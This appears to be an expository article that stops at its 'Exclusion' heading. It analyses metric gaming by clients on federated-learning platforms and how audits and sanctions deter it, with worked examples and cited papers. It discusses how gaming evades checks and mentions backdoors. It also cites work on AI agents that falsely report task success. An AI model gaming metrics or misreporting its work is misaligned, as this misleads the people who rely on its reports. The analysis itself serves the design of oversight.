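# Audits and sanctions against metric gaming, and the risk of deterring benign cooperation

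## Metrics, gaming and cooperation on a shared training platform

In federated learning, several organisations train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. A hospital, for instance, trains a copy of the model on its own patients' scans and shares only the updated copy. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, give the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained models this way. The contributing organisations are called clients, and the operator runs the platform and sets its rules.

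Taking part uses a client's computing time and risks leaking private information, so an operator may encourage clients to stay by rewarding them according to a measured score. Some clients will then find ways to raise the score without improving the model in the way that matters. The operator can audit clients and punish those it catches. However, audits that react to unusual behaviour can also catch clients whose behaviour is beneficial, such as hospitals that work together, so heavy enforcement can also do harm. Kim, Jeong and Oh (2025) formulated this problem as a game in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*. The paper, which they later revised substantially, also supplied most of the vocabulary for the problem.

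### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. *FWeb3* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for federated learning with payments, describes the usual sequence. The operator picks a set of clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it for a fixed number of steps on its own data and sends back the result. The operator then combines the returned models, most famously by federated averaging, which takes the mean of the clients' model weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of training examples.

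After the averaging, the operator scores each client by estimating how much its update improved the shared model, for example by the gain in accuracy on some test. These scores determine the rewards. One simple estimate is the leave-one-out score, which is the full model's performance minus its performance without that client's update. If the shared model classifies 90 per cent of the test images correctly with the client's update and 88 per cent without it, the client scores two points.

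An operator that does not trust every client also audits some or all of them, using tests beyond the ordinary score, and sanctions those the audit flags. Kim and colleagues describe a platform's policy by four rules: how the operator evaluates, what it discloses to clients, how it rewards them and how it audits them. Clients take these rules into account when choosing how to behave.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how peers who joined over the internet trained a language model with 72 billion parameters. In each round, a validator scores the peers' updates and selects which ones enter the shared model. It runs quick checks on every peer, such as whether the peer is in sync with the main model, but it evaluates only some peers in depth, and on a small amount of data. The in-depth test measures how much an update improves the model on the data assigned to that peer and how much on other data.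 A peer that has trained as instructed should produce a larger improvement on its assigned data, so it receives a negative score if the improvement is larger on the other data.

Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of projects between established organisations. All of them described projects that rest on legal contracts, which include penalties for violations. Clients and platforms did not actively consider contribution scores, except for one group of academic researchers who estimated contributions on a system separate from the clients' own network. Hospital consortia that pay their members by score are therefore still found mostly in research papers, and open networks come closer to paying this way.

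### Why the operator sees scores and not conduct

The arrangement that protects clients' data also hides their behaviour. The operator receives a changed model but does not watch the training, and it cannot check which examples a client used or left out. On an open network, the client also controls the software. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes a system in which peers can freely modify the code on their own machines, and the validator steers them through incentives. For example, the validator ignores updates that arrive outside a set time window, and peers who want to stay synchronised with the main model have to ignore them too.

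The operator often cannot see individual updates. An update can reveal information about the data behind it, so platforms may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the operator only the combined update. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the client can then compute its own leave-one-out score, because only the client can subtract its update from the shared model. The client reports this score to the operator, so a selfish client can report a better score than it computed. The paper proposes a score that the operator assembles from the other clients' calculations, so that no client can directly set its own.

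The operator also may not see the testing itself. It can evaluate the model on a central test set that it keeps, or it can ask the clients to evaluate the model on their own data. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that in the second case the clients return only summaries such as accuracy, loss and counts.

Full access to the updates would only partly solve the problem, because contribution scores change for reasons unrelated to conduct. When Pejo and colleagues changed the rule for combining updates while every client stayed honest, the scores shifted substantially. They also built two attacks, one that raises the attacker's own score and one that lowers a chosen rival's score, both designed to leave the shared model's performance largely intact. A high or low score is thus weak evidence of the quality of a client's work.

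### Metric, welfare and gaming

The metric is the score the operator sees and rewards, and welfare is the real performance the score is meant to represent. The two diverge whenever the test covers only part of what matters.

Gaming is behaviour that raises a metric while lowering welfare. Suppose a platform trains a model to recognise skin conditions, and the operator rewards clients according to accuracy on a public test made up of common conditions. A client can fit the test more closely by dropping the rare classes from its training data. This raises the client's score but makes the model worse for patients with rare conditions.

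Kim and colleagues write ΔM for the change in the metric, and ΔW for the change in welfare, when one client alters its behaviour and the others keep theirs. They define gaming as ΔM > 0 with ΔW < 0. They also have a broader category that includes ΔW = 0, which could cover a client that inflates a self-reported score without touching the model. Honest improvement raises both. For example, a client that corrects mislabelled images of common conditions improves its score on the public test and benefits patients. The definition of gaming doesn't depend on intent, so a client that leaves out rare classes through carelessness is gaming too. Conversely, a client that adds difficult, rare examples may raise welfare but lower its own score, and it will then lose money if its reward depends only on the metric.

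Kim and colleagues ran a small version of the rare-class case on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten classes. They called five classes the "head" and the other five the "tail". The metric was accuracy on the head classes in a public test, and welfare was accuracy on the tail classes in a hidden test. Thirty clients trained for 40 rounds, first with all of them honest and then with 30 per cent discarding the tail classes and fitting their models to the public test. The results below are averages over the last ten rounds.

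| | All clients honest | 30% of clients gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Metric (head classes, public test) | 0.868 | 0.972 |
| Welfare (tail classes, hidden test) | 0.898 | 0.862 |
| Overall test accuracy | 0.877 | 0.888 |

In the last row, overall accuracy rose, so an operator who watched the metric and overall accuracy would have seen the change as progress. It counts as gaming only because the experimenters had defined welfare as accuracy on the tail classes. If they had defined it as overall accuracy, the same clients would have improved it modestly, so an operator has to define welfare before it can tell who is gaming.

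Gaming by many clients can become a gaming equilibrium, a stable situation in which none of them gains by stopping alone. If thirty clients of equal size all drop the rare skin conditions and one goes back to honest training, that client has only a thirtieth of the influence on the shared model. The model hardly improves on the rare classes, while the client loses reward because its public score falls behind the others'. All thirty might prefer a platform on which nobody games, but none has a reason to stop first. The Fashion-MNIST run measures the damage from gaming but does not demonstrate such an equilibrium, because the experimenters fixed in advance which clients would game.

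### Benign cooperation and collusion

Clients can also act together. Suppose three hospitals find that the model's stated confidence is too high on their scans. They exchange a small set of calibration data, which are scans with known diagnoses. Each hospital uses these to correct the model's confidence and adjusts its training accordingly. The shared model becomes more reliable, which benefits all three. This is benign cooperation, meaning joint action by several clients that benefits them and raises welfare. Kim and colleagues mention shared calibration signals, pooled audits and stable coalitions of participants as examples.

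As a side effect, the three hospitals' updates now look alike. An operator would expect the same pattern from clients that copy one another, or from one party registered under three names. FoolsGold, one of the defences that Kim and colleagues review, gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously similar. Kim and colleagues also propose testing pairs and groups of clients for correlated anomalies. Hospitals that cooperate in good faith are likely to trigger such tests more often than a hospital that works alone.

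Collusion is joint action that lowers welfare. If the three hospitals had agreed to leave out the rare conditions and share tricks for the public test, their updates might have been just as similar to one another. The two cases differ in their effect on welfare, which the operator does not observe directly.

The formal definition in Kim and colleagues compares cooperation with a baseline, such as honest work by everyone. Welfare must rise above the baseline. Without sanctions, no member of the group may lose by taking part, and at least one must gain. Read literally, the formula for this second condition is flawed because it calculates each member's payoff with everyone else, including partners, still at the baseline. A hospital gains nothing from calibration sharing if its partners do not respond, so the formula would exclude cooperation that benefits members only when others join in. It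 would be more sensible to compare each member's payoff when the whole group cooperates with its payoff when nobody does.

### The Price of Gaming and the Price of Cooperation

To put a number on the damage, Kim and colleagues define the Price of Gaming as the share of honest-case welfare that is lost when clients game:

$$\text{Price of Gaming} = \frac{W_{\text{honest}} - W_{\text{gaming}}}{W_{\text{honest}}}$$

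Here W_honest is the welfare of the best outcome that the platform's rules allow when no client games, and W_gaming is the welfare of the gaming equilibrium. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means that gaming has eliminated all of the achievable welfare. If several gaming equilibria are possible, a cautious operator can use the worst of them. The Fashion-MNIST run replaces the equilibrium with a fixed share of gaming clients. Its loss is (0.898 − 0.862) / 0.898, or about 0.040, which means that the platform lost 4 per cent of its accuracy on the tail classes.

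The figure depends heavily on the honest benchmark, which in an experiment is a run without gaming or attacks, and that run may be poor. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Under one of the two defences they tried, welfare was 0.382 without any attack and 0.502 during an attack that fed the platform poisoned updates, which gives a price of about −0.32. They caution against reading a negative value as a benefit of gaming, because the benchmark may have been far from the best achievable.

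Cooperation has a formula of the same shape:

$$\text{Price of Cooperation} = \frac{W_{\text{cooperation}} - W_{\text{baseline}}}{|W_{\text{baseline}}|}$$

Despite the name, a positive Price of Cooperation is a gain. It is +0.05 if calibration sharing raises welfare from 0.80 to 0.84, and −0.05 if collusion lowers it to 0.76. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline keeps the sign correct on scales where welfare can be negative.

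The Price of Gaming measures a loss relative to honest behaviour, whereas the Price of Cooperation measures a change from the group's starting point, where many clients may already be gaming. Three clients that agree to stop gaming would therefore show a positive Price of Cooperation, even though they had only repaired damage they caused themselves.

### Auditing more often, flagging more readily, punishing harder

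Audit sensitivity is the probability that an audit flags a client that is gaming, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a client that is not gaming. A single false-alarm rate rarely describes an audit well because the rate can vary among clients that are not gaming. It may be much higher for the three cooperating hospitals than for a hospital on its own.

Exposure, written D, is the probability that the operator flags and sanctions a given behaviour in a round. It depends on how often audits take place as well as on their results. If the operator audits a client in half of all rounds, the audit flags gaming with probability 0.8, and every flag brings a sanction, then the exposure of gaming is 0.4. Sanction strength, written α, is the loss that the operator imposes on a client each time it flags that client. (In the first version of the paper by Kim and co-authors the same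 letter stands for something else, the weight of a penalty on manipulation that does not serve welfare.) A client's expected payoff U in a round is then

$$U = V - \alpha D$$

where V is what the behaviour brings before sanctions.

An operator can make enforcement stricter in three ways. It can audit more often. Auditing a client in every round instead of every second round doubles the exposure of gaming, cooperation and honest work alike. It can also flag on weaker grounds for suspicion. This raises both sensitivity and false alarms, usually by unequal amounts, so the audit may become better or worse at separating gaming from everything else. Or it can punish harder, which raises α and leaves every exposure unchanged.

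The payoff formula depends on α and D only through their product. Doubling the number of audits therefore has the same effect on a client's expected payoff as doubling the sanction, although the audits cost the operator more. Flagging more readily is not equivalent to either change, because it alters the exposures relative to one another. The validator in *Covenant-72B* has separate settings for the number of peers it evaluates in depth, the size of the negative score, and the difference between assigned and other data that triggers that score.

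### A worked example

On a hypothetical platform, honest work is worth 2 per round to a client, compared with staying away. Cooperation is worth 4 more than honest work to each member, for a total of 6, but a client that attempts it without a partner gains nothing extra. Gaming is worth 10 more than honest work, for a total of 12. All amounts are in arbitrary units, before sanctions.

The operator audits equally often throughout but can choose among three settings, of which A flags least readily and C most readily. The exposures per round are:

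| Audit setting | Honest client | Cooperating client | Gaming client |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

In setting A, the operator wrongly sanctions an honest client about once in fifty rounds and catches a gaming client in roughly two rounds out of five. Setting B catches gaming about twice as often but produces many more false alarms against cooperating clients. Moving from B to C, by contrast, raises the probability of sanction by 0.13 for both honest and gaming clients, so the gap between them stays at 0.75, while the probability for a cooperating client more than doubles.

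If the operator picks setting A and a sanction strength of 10, an honest client can expect to gain 2 − 10 × 0.02 = 1.8 per round, a cooperating client 6 − 10 × 0.07 = 5.3, and a gaming client 12 − 10 × 0.42 = 7.8. Sanctions reduce the gain from gaming by more than a third, but a client still gains the most by gaming.

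## How much detection and punishment it takes to deter gaming

On the hypothetical platform, gaming was still the most profitable choice under audit setting A with a sanction of 10. The usual method for working out how much detection and punishment would be enough to deter it comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated an offence as an ordinary economic choice. People commit it if they expect more utility from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, differences in what people stand to gain and lose are enough to explain why some offend, without assuming unusual motives. For someone who cares only about averages, the expected penalty is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size, like the term αD in a client's payoff.

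Becker mainly asked how much enforcement a society should pay for. Detection uses police time, court time and equipment. He cited estimates that US public spending on seven major felonies in 1965 was about $500 per reported offence and about $2,000 per arrest. He therefore looked for the mix of spending and punishment that minimises the combined loss from offences and enforcement, and he accepted that some offences would go unpunished. An operator faces a similar trade-off, because thorough audits take computing time, and deterring the last few gaming clients may use more resources than it saves.

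### The minimum sanction

Kim and colleagues apply this reasoning to a client whose peers are all honest. Let V_h and V_g be what honest work and gaming bring before sanctions, and let D_h and D_g be their exposures. Since a client's expected payoff is V − αD, honest work pays better than gaming when

$$V_h - \alpha D_h > V_g - \alpha D_g$$

Collecting the sanctions on one side gives α(D_g − D_h) > V_g − V_h. If gaming has the higher exposure, the minimum sanction is therefore

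$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{V_g - V_h}{D_g - D_h}$$

The sanction needed to cancel the gain from gaming is that gain divided by the difference in exposure between gaming and honest work. False alarms enter the formula because a client that stops gaming can still be sanctioned. In setting A, stopping lowers the client's exposure from 0.42 to 0.02, so each unit of sanction adds only 0.40 to the advantage of honest work. The operator therefore needs 10 / 0.40 = 25 units to cancel a gain of 10.

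| Audit setting | Difference in exposure | Minimum sanction | Honest client's average loss at that sanction | Honest client's remaining payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 13.3 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| C | 0.75 | 13.3 | 2.67 | −0.67 |

Moving from A to B nearly halves the minimum sanction, because detection rises by 0.40 and false alarms rise by only 0.05. Moving from B to C raises the expected penalty for gaming and for honest work by the same amount, so a client that compares the two has no more reason to be honest.

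Setting C is worse than B. At a sanction of 13.3, an honest client in setting C loses 2.67 per round to false alarms, but its work is worth only 2, so it would do better to leave. Honest clients stay only if the sanction is below 10, so no sanction can keep them and also stop gaming, which requires a sanction above 13.3.

The minimum sanction depends on the difference between the two exposures, while the reliability of a flag depends on their ratio. If one client in ten is gaming and the rest are honest, a flagged client is gaming about 70 per cent of the time in setting A, 57 per cent in B and 35 per cent in C. Setting A has the most reliable flags, but it needs the heaviest sanction because it misses more than half of the gaming. Flags also become less reliable as deterrence succeeds. Once no client games, every flag is a false alarm, and in setting B honest clients still lose almost half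 the value of their work to sanctions.

If honest work and gaming are equally exposed to sanctions, as they would be if the operator punished clients at random, no sanction can deter gaming. If honest work is more exposed, sanctions push clients towards gaming. This could happen to a hospital whose honest updates look odd because its patients are unusual.

A platform may also face several kinds of gaming. Suppose a subtler method brings only 4 more than honest work but has an exposure of 0.12 in setting A. Its minimum sanction is 4 / (0.12 − 0.02) = 40, compared with 25 for the more lucrative method. An operator that wants to deter every kind it knows of has to calculate the minimum for each and use the largest.

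### The same threshold with several ways to cheat

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a very similar condition for institutions that score applicants. Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when people adapt to them. In this model, a lender or an admissions office sets a score that applicants must reach. Applicants who fall short can actually improve or fake some of their features, and the institution chooses how often to check each feature and how heavily to punish faking.

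In one of their examples, an applicant is one point short. A genuine credential would close the gap at a cost of 0.6, and a genuine rise in income would cost 0.8. Faking the income figure costs 0.3, and faking a self-reported asset figure costs 0.2. The applicant values acceptance at 1 and exposure as a cheat at −1, so detection means a loss of 2, with 1 from the missed acceptance and 1 from the penalty.

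The cheapest honest route costs 0.6, which is 0.4 more than faking assets and 0.3 more than faking income. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that gaming on a feature stops when the detection probability multiplied by the loss on detection reaches the cost saved by faking it. Here that means a detection probability of 20 per cent for assets and 15 per cent for income. The applicant therefore fakes the assets if the institution detects 5 per cent of fakes on each feature, and earns the credential if it detects 40 per cent.

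This is the minimum-sanction formula with no false alarms against honest applicants. The example also shows that auditing only the most attractive way of cheating isn't enough, because applicants will stop cheating only when no method leaves them better off than being honest. If the institution detected 40 per cent of fake asset figures but only 5 per cent of fake income figures, the applicant would switch to faking income. That would cost 0.3 plus an expected loss of 0.1, which is still less than the credential costs.

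Audits are hard to allocate well when applicants can cheat through different, overlapping sets of features. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that this allocation problem is NP-hard when the institution has a fixed inspection budget, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. An efficient method exists if the institution instead pays a fixed price for each unit of inspection and wants only to deter as much gaming as it can for the money.

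Deterrence does not always lead to honest work, either. If qualifying honestly takes more effort than acceptance is worth, an applicant who stops cheating gives up. Similarly, a client on a training platform might leave if it has too little good data to earn rewards honestly.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti then add false alarms and find that auditing beyond the threshold does harm. To put numbers on their formula, suppose that half of all applicants are qualified and the other half can get in only by faking, at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1, the loss on detection is 2, and an audit flags honest applicants at 60 per cent of the rate at which it catches fakes. (This is a very poor audit, chosen to make the effect visible.)

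Without audits, every applicant gets in and half the decisions are correct. As the detection probability rises towards 0.4, the share of correct decisions climbs slowly to 58 per cent, because the audit catches some fakes. At 0.4 the unqualified applicants stop trying, and the share jumps to 88 per cent. Further auditing affects only the honest applicants, and the share falls to 75 per cent as the detection probability rises to 0.83. At that point qualified applicants stop applying, and the share drops to 50 per cent.

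### When detection and punishment can replace each other

Only the product of exposure and sanction matters to a client that cares about averages, so an operator can often lower one by raising the other. Suppose that in setting A the operator audits each client in half of all rounds. Auditing every round would double the exposures to 0.84 for gaming and 0.04 for honest work, and the minimum sanction would fall from 25 to 12.5. An honest client would still lose 0.5 per round on average, since it would incur half the sanction twice as often. The operator could get a similar minimum by flagging on weaker grounds, as in setting B, but an honest client would then lose 0.93 per round. More frequent audits are therefore the better way to lower the sanction if the operator has the resources for them.

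The operator could also audit less often and raise the sanction. If it audited a tenth as often as in setting A, a sanction of 250 could keep gaming unprofitable. A small chance of an enormous penalty appears to be the cheapest policy, because audits cost money and raising the sanction costs almost nothing, but there are several reasons it may not work.

A contract or a law may limit what the operator can take from a client. If the limit is 20, the difference in exposure has to be at least 10 / 20 = 0.5, which setting A doesn't reach. A client may also have little to lose. If a small company can lose at most 8, a nominal sanction of 250 takes only 8 from it, which is less than a gain of 10 even if detection is certain. The operator would then have to reduce the gain, for instance by rewarding something closer to welfare. How much a client loses also depends on the form of the penalty, such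 as a fine, exclusion or a score reset.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse an institution that checks all clients at the same rate, even though detection hurts some more than others. The checks deter clients whose loss from being detected is at least the gain from gaming divided by the detection probability, so those who would lose least are the hardest to deter. Suppose the gain is 10 and the losses are spread evenly between 10 and 50. A detection probability of 0.5 deters every client who would lose 20 or more, which is three-quarters of them.

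Deterring the remaining quarter would require certain detection. If certain detection costs as much as deterring the whole population is worth, and the cost rises in proportion to the detection probability, the best policy is to stop at a probability of 0.5. Some gaming then remains on a well-run platform, as in Becker's analysis, and this alone does not show that the audits have failed.

The harm from false accusations is a further limit. In the model of Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, an institution that ignores this harm always chooses the highest permitted penalty and the lowest detection rate that still deters. A planner who cares about honest applicants chooses differently. Suppose that the harm of a false accusation grows with the square of the penalty. With deterrence held constant, doubling the penalty halves the number of false accusations but makes each one four times as harmful, so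 the total harm doubles. The planner weighs this against the savings from less frequent detection, and the best loss on detection, L, is

$$L^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2(qf + c)}{\kappa q f}}$$

Here q is the share of applicants who are honest, f is the false-alarm rate as a fraction of the detection rate, c is the cost of detection, and κ is the weight on the harm. With q = 0.5, f = 0.1, c = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, the best penalty is 10. The formula does not include the gain from gaming, so if that gain doubles from 4 to 8, the planner keeps the penalty at 10 and raises the detection probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The exact result depends on the assumption about how harm grows, but it gives a reason to improve detection when the gain from gaming is larger.

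People may also respond differently to the probability of punishment and its size, even when the average loss is the same. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability affects offending more than changing the size. As far as he knew, no prominent theory of crime explained this, but expected-utility theory can accommodate it if offenders like taking risks. A 40 per cent chance of losing 25 and a 4 per cent chance of losing 250 both give an average loss of 10, but the second would deter someone who likes risk less, and would probably deter a cautious hospital more. The view Becker reports comes from experience with individual offenders, so it is weak evidence about how organisations on a training platform would react.

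Research on tax evasion partly supports this. Chica, Hernández and colleagues (2021), in *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes*, cite a bargaining model by Fedeli and Forte in which raising the probability of inspection works better than raising penalties. They also note that the standard economic model cannot explain why fraud is often low where both penalties and detection rates are low. If clients resemble taxpayers, some will remain honest even when the sanction is below the calculated minimum.

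Chica and colleagues also point out that taxpayers rarely know the true audit probability and form their own estimates. Harsher penalties therefore have one practical advantage over more frequent audits, because everyone can read a published penalty. An operator that doubles its audits without announcing it will catch more gaming, but the increase will deter clients only once they realise the risk has changed.

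### Combining several checks

An operator that cannot make one audit sensitive enough may be able to combine several. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a preprint about personal AI agents that report their own success on tasks, gives a simple bound. If check k detects a false claim with probability s_k, and the checks work independently, the probability that all K checks miss it is

$$(1 - s_1)(1 - s_2)\cdots(1 - s_K)$$

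Three checks that each detect half of all false claims would leave at most 12.5 per cent undetected, and a fourth would reduce this to 6.25 per cent.

Su calls this a limit on the rate of gaming, assuming that a detected false claim brings no profit and an undetected one earns the same as a true success. But the bound limits how many false claims get past the checks, not how many the agents make. If detection only means losing the payment for that claim, an agent that fails has nothing to lose by lying, so deterrence still requires a sanction. With a gain of 10 and no false alarms, the minimum sanction is 20 for one check that catches half of all gaming, and 10 / 0.875, or about 11.4, for three checks that together catch 87.5%.

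Independence is a strong assumption. If three checks all use the same public test set, a client that has fitted its model to that test set will pass all three, so the second and third add nothing. Su recommends stating where independence fails and reporting false claims separately for each type of check, because self-reports, records of an agent's actions and automatic tests have different weaknesses.

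The bound also leaves out false alarms, which accumulate when the operator sanctions a client for failing any check. Suppose each check detects gaming with probability 0.5 and flags an honest client with probability 0.1, and the gain from gaming is still 10.

| Number of independent checks | Exposure of gaming | Exposure of honest work | Minimum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 25.0 |
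| 2 | 0.750 | 0.190 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.271 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 0.344 | 16.8 |

The fourth check makes the outcome slightly worse because little gaming is left to find, while most honest clients can still be wrongly flagged. Setting C is no better than B for the same reason.

### Gradual deterrence

In the account so far, a client games until the sanction reaches a threshold and then stops. In the first version of the paper by Kim and colleagues, heavier sanctions keep reducing manipulation but never eliminate it.

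In that version, a client can change its behaviour in several directions and by any amount. The vector u points in the direction in which welfare rises, and r points in the direction in which the client's reward rises fastest. Each further step costs the client more than the last, and the curvature measures how quickly this cost grows. The sanction α increases the curvature for movement at right angles to u, which doesn't help welfare.

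Kim and colleagues then calculate the largest net reward that a client could gain without improving welfare, which they call the Manipulability Index. To keep it at or below a tolerance τ, it is enough to set the sanction at

$$\alpha_{\min}(\tau) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\lVert r_\perp \rVert^2}{2\tau} - \lambda\right\}$$

where r_⊥ is the part of r at right angles to u, and λ is the smallest curvature in those directions before any sanction.

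In an example with two directions, welfare rises along (1, 0), the reward direction is (1, 3), the curvature is 1 and the tolerance is 0.5. The part of the reward direction that does not serve welfare is (0, 3), with squared length 9, so the required sanction is 9 / (2 × 0.5) − 1 = 8. With a sanction of α, the client's best manipulation has size 3 / (1 + α) and brings a gain of 9 / (2(1 + α)), which gives the following values.

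| Sanction α | Size of manipulation | Client's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The first unit of sanction halves the gain, but reducing it from 0.50 to 0.25 takes nine more units. Kim and colleagues found the same steep fall followed by a long flat stretch in numerical tests, and they advise operators to align rewards with welfare before relying on heavier sanctions.

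The index also covers manipulation that doesn't lower welfare. In the two-direction case, the client's best manipulation leaves welfare unchanged and only earns an undeserved reward. The sanction is hard to apply because it has to fall only on the part of a client's behaviour that doesn't serve welfare, and the operator cannot observe welfare directly.

Whether deterrence is sudden or gradual depends partly on how audits work. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's main model, an audit is equally likely to detect a fake of any size, so an applicant who fakes a feature has no reason to fake it less. When they let detection depend on size, audits affect how much applicants fake as well as whether they fake, and an applicant can do better by spreading a fake over several features than by concentrating it on one. If larger gaps are easier to detect, a client that removes rare classes from its training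 data might remove two instead of five.

Differences between clients can also make sudden individual responses look gradual in the total. Suppose each client has its own threshold and the gains from gaming are spread evenly between 0 and 10. In setting A, a sanction of 12.5 deters half the clients, and a sanction of 25 deters all of them. An operator that sees only the decline in total gaming cannot tell whether every client is gaming a little less or some have stopped completely.

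### Why a gaming equilibrium can survive the minimum sanction

The minimum sanction deters gaming on a platform that is already honest, but it may not be enough to stop gaming once everyone is doing it, because a client's exposure can depend on what the other clients do. Suppose the operator can investigate only a few cases in each round and starts with the most suspicious. If every client games in setting A, the investigations are spread over many more cases, and each gaming client's exposure falls from 0.42 to 0.20. An honest client now looks less suspicious than the rest, so its exposure falls to 0. If gaming still brings 10 more than honest work, the sanction needed to make one client stop is 10 / (0.20 − 0) = 50, twice the minimum of 25.

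At a sanction of 30, a client's expected payoff per round is as follows.

| | Client works honestly | Client games |
|---|---|---|
| All other clients are honest | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| All other clients are gaming | 2.0 | 6.0 |

If the sanction is between 25 and 50, a client does best by copying the others, so an honest platform stays honest and a gaming platform keeps gaming. Below 25, gaming is the better choice whatever the others do, and above 50, honest work is.

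*Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2022) examines the same problem for a government that can act against only a limited number of taxpayers and chooses them at random. The threat is enough to deter any one person from evading when most people pay, but not when most people evade, because the government then has too many evaders to pursue. Widespread payment and widespread evasion can each persist under the same rules.

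The first version of the paper by Kim and colleagues contains a related theorem for training platforms. If manipulation by some clients makes it more attractive to others, a platform settles at the lowest stable level of manipulation when it starts with little and at the highest when it starts with a lot. The two levels may be the same.

A sanction just above the minimum can also stop deterring gaming once a few clients game. Suppose the exposures change steadily from their honest-platform values to their stretched values as the share of gaming clients rises. With a sanction of 26, gaming becomes profitable for everyone else once about 8 per cent of clients game, which is three clients out of thirty. With a sanction of 30 the tipping point is one-third, and with a sanction of 40 it is three-quarters. An operator may therefore want a margin above the minimum even if it has measured all the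 exposures correctly, although a larger margin harms honest clients more and may deter useful cooperation.

The operator in this example could escape a gaming equilibrium by raising the sanction above 50 for a while. As clients return to honest work, the audits become less stretched, and a sanction of 30 is enough again. The operator could also add audit capacity or change the order in which it audits clients. Chassang and colleagues show that, in settings without behavioural complications, prioritised enforcement can make high compliance the only outcome consistent with rational choice.

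Suppose an operator detects all gaming but can punish only one of its thirty clients per round. If all of them game and the operator picks one at random, each faces a one-in-thirty risk, so the sanction must exceed 300 to outweigh a gain of 10. If the operator instead publishes a ranking and promises to punish the highest-ranked client that games, the top client is certain to be punished if it games, so a sanction just above 10 deters it. The second client can work this out, so it expects to be the highest-ranked offender if it games, and it is deterred too. The same reasoning applies to each client down the list.

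In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang tried this approach with 13,432 property taxpayers in a district of Lima. The method ranks taxpayers by how much they are likely to pay and how much enforcement capacity they are likely to use. The authorities threaten a small group they have the capacity to pursue, then move on to the next group as capacity becomes free. Using a model of taxpayer behaviour, Kapon and colleagues estimate that this would raise revenue by 11.3 per cent with the same number of collection actions. The result is encouraging, but a platform operator first has to detect gaming, while a tax office can see who has not paid. A ranking would therefore work less well on a platform whose audits often miss gaming or flag honest clients.

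Adding capacity or changing the order of audits also won't help if auditors judge clients by comparing them with one another. Chica and colleagues study a similar dependence between buyers and sellers in value added tax, where both declare each sale. In their model, the perceived risk of an inspection depends on whether one or both of them misreport. For some values of the tax at stake and the audit risk, the buyer and seller face a coordination game in which honest trade and joint fraud are both stable.

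On a training platform, an audit that looks for unusual updates would catch a lone gaming client among honest ones. If nearly every client games, an honest client's updates are unusual, so the audit could be more likely to flag that client than the gaming ones. A heavier sanction would then give clients even less reason to stop gaming.

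## Fines, exclusion and score resets

An operator can set a sanction strength of, say, 14 only indirectly, by choosing a penalty such as a fine, a period of exclusion or the loss of an accumulated score. The same penalty may harm one client much more than another. The harm also has to fall within a workable range, where it is large enough to make gaming unprofitable but small enough to leave benign cooperation worthwhile.

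The lower end of this range is the minimum sanction. The upper end is the cooperation limit, the sanction at which the extra loss to false alarms cancels the gain from cooperating. On the hypothetical platform, cooperation brings 4 more than honest work, and in audit setting A it raises a client's exposure from 0.02 to 0.07, so the limit is 4 / 0.05 = 80. The same calculation gives 4 / 0.25 = 16 in setting B and 4 / 0.50 = 8 in setting C. The workable range therefore runs from 25 to 80 in setting A and from 13.3 to 16 in setting B. Setting C has no workable range, because cooperation stops being worthwhile at 8, well before the sanction reaches the 13.3 needed to deter gaming.

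In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues mention disqualification and score resets as possible responses when an audit finds memorised training data or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave). But they represent every sanction the same way, by one number up to a fixed cap.

### Fines

A fine takes a client's money but lets the client keep participating. In setting B, a fine of 14 leaves an honest client with an average of 1.02 per round, a cooperating client with 1.52 and a gaming client with 0.52, which is the order the operator wants. A wrongly fined cooperator can keep working with its partners, and the operator can refund the money after a successful appeal. Kim and colleagues recommend that stronger interventions come with better explanations and a way to appeal.

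Fines also cost the platform little, because the money can pay for audits or go to other clients. But an operator that keeps the fines has a reason to flag too many clients, so giving the money to other clients may be better.

The main difficulty with fines is collecting them. An operator that pays rewards every round can withhold only what it currently owes. It could require a deposit and deduct fines from it, but the deposit of 25 needed in setting A is more than a participant earns from twelve rounds of honest work. A small hospital may be unable to tie up that much money, so the deposit could keep it from joining even though it has done nothing wrong.

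A large company may treat fines as a business cost. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an Australian case in which a court fined two waste companies AU$30 million and AU$3.5 million for agreeing on higher prices. The court also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing corporations for five years. A platform operator cannot impose such penalties on a client's managers.

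A contract can also cap fines too low to end a gaming equilibrium. In setting A, ending it takes a sanction above 50. Even a fine that can be paid and collected may not work as calculated, since fines have sometimes backfired in experiments with people.

### Exclusion
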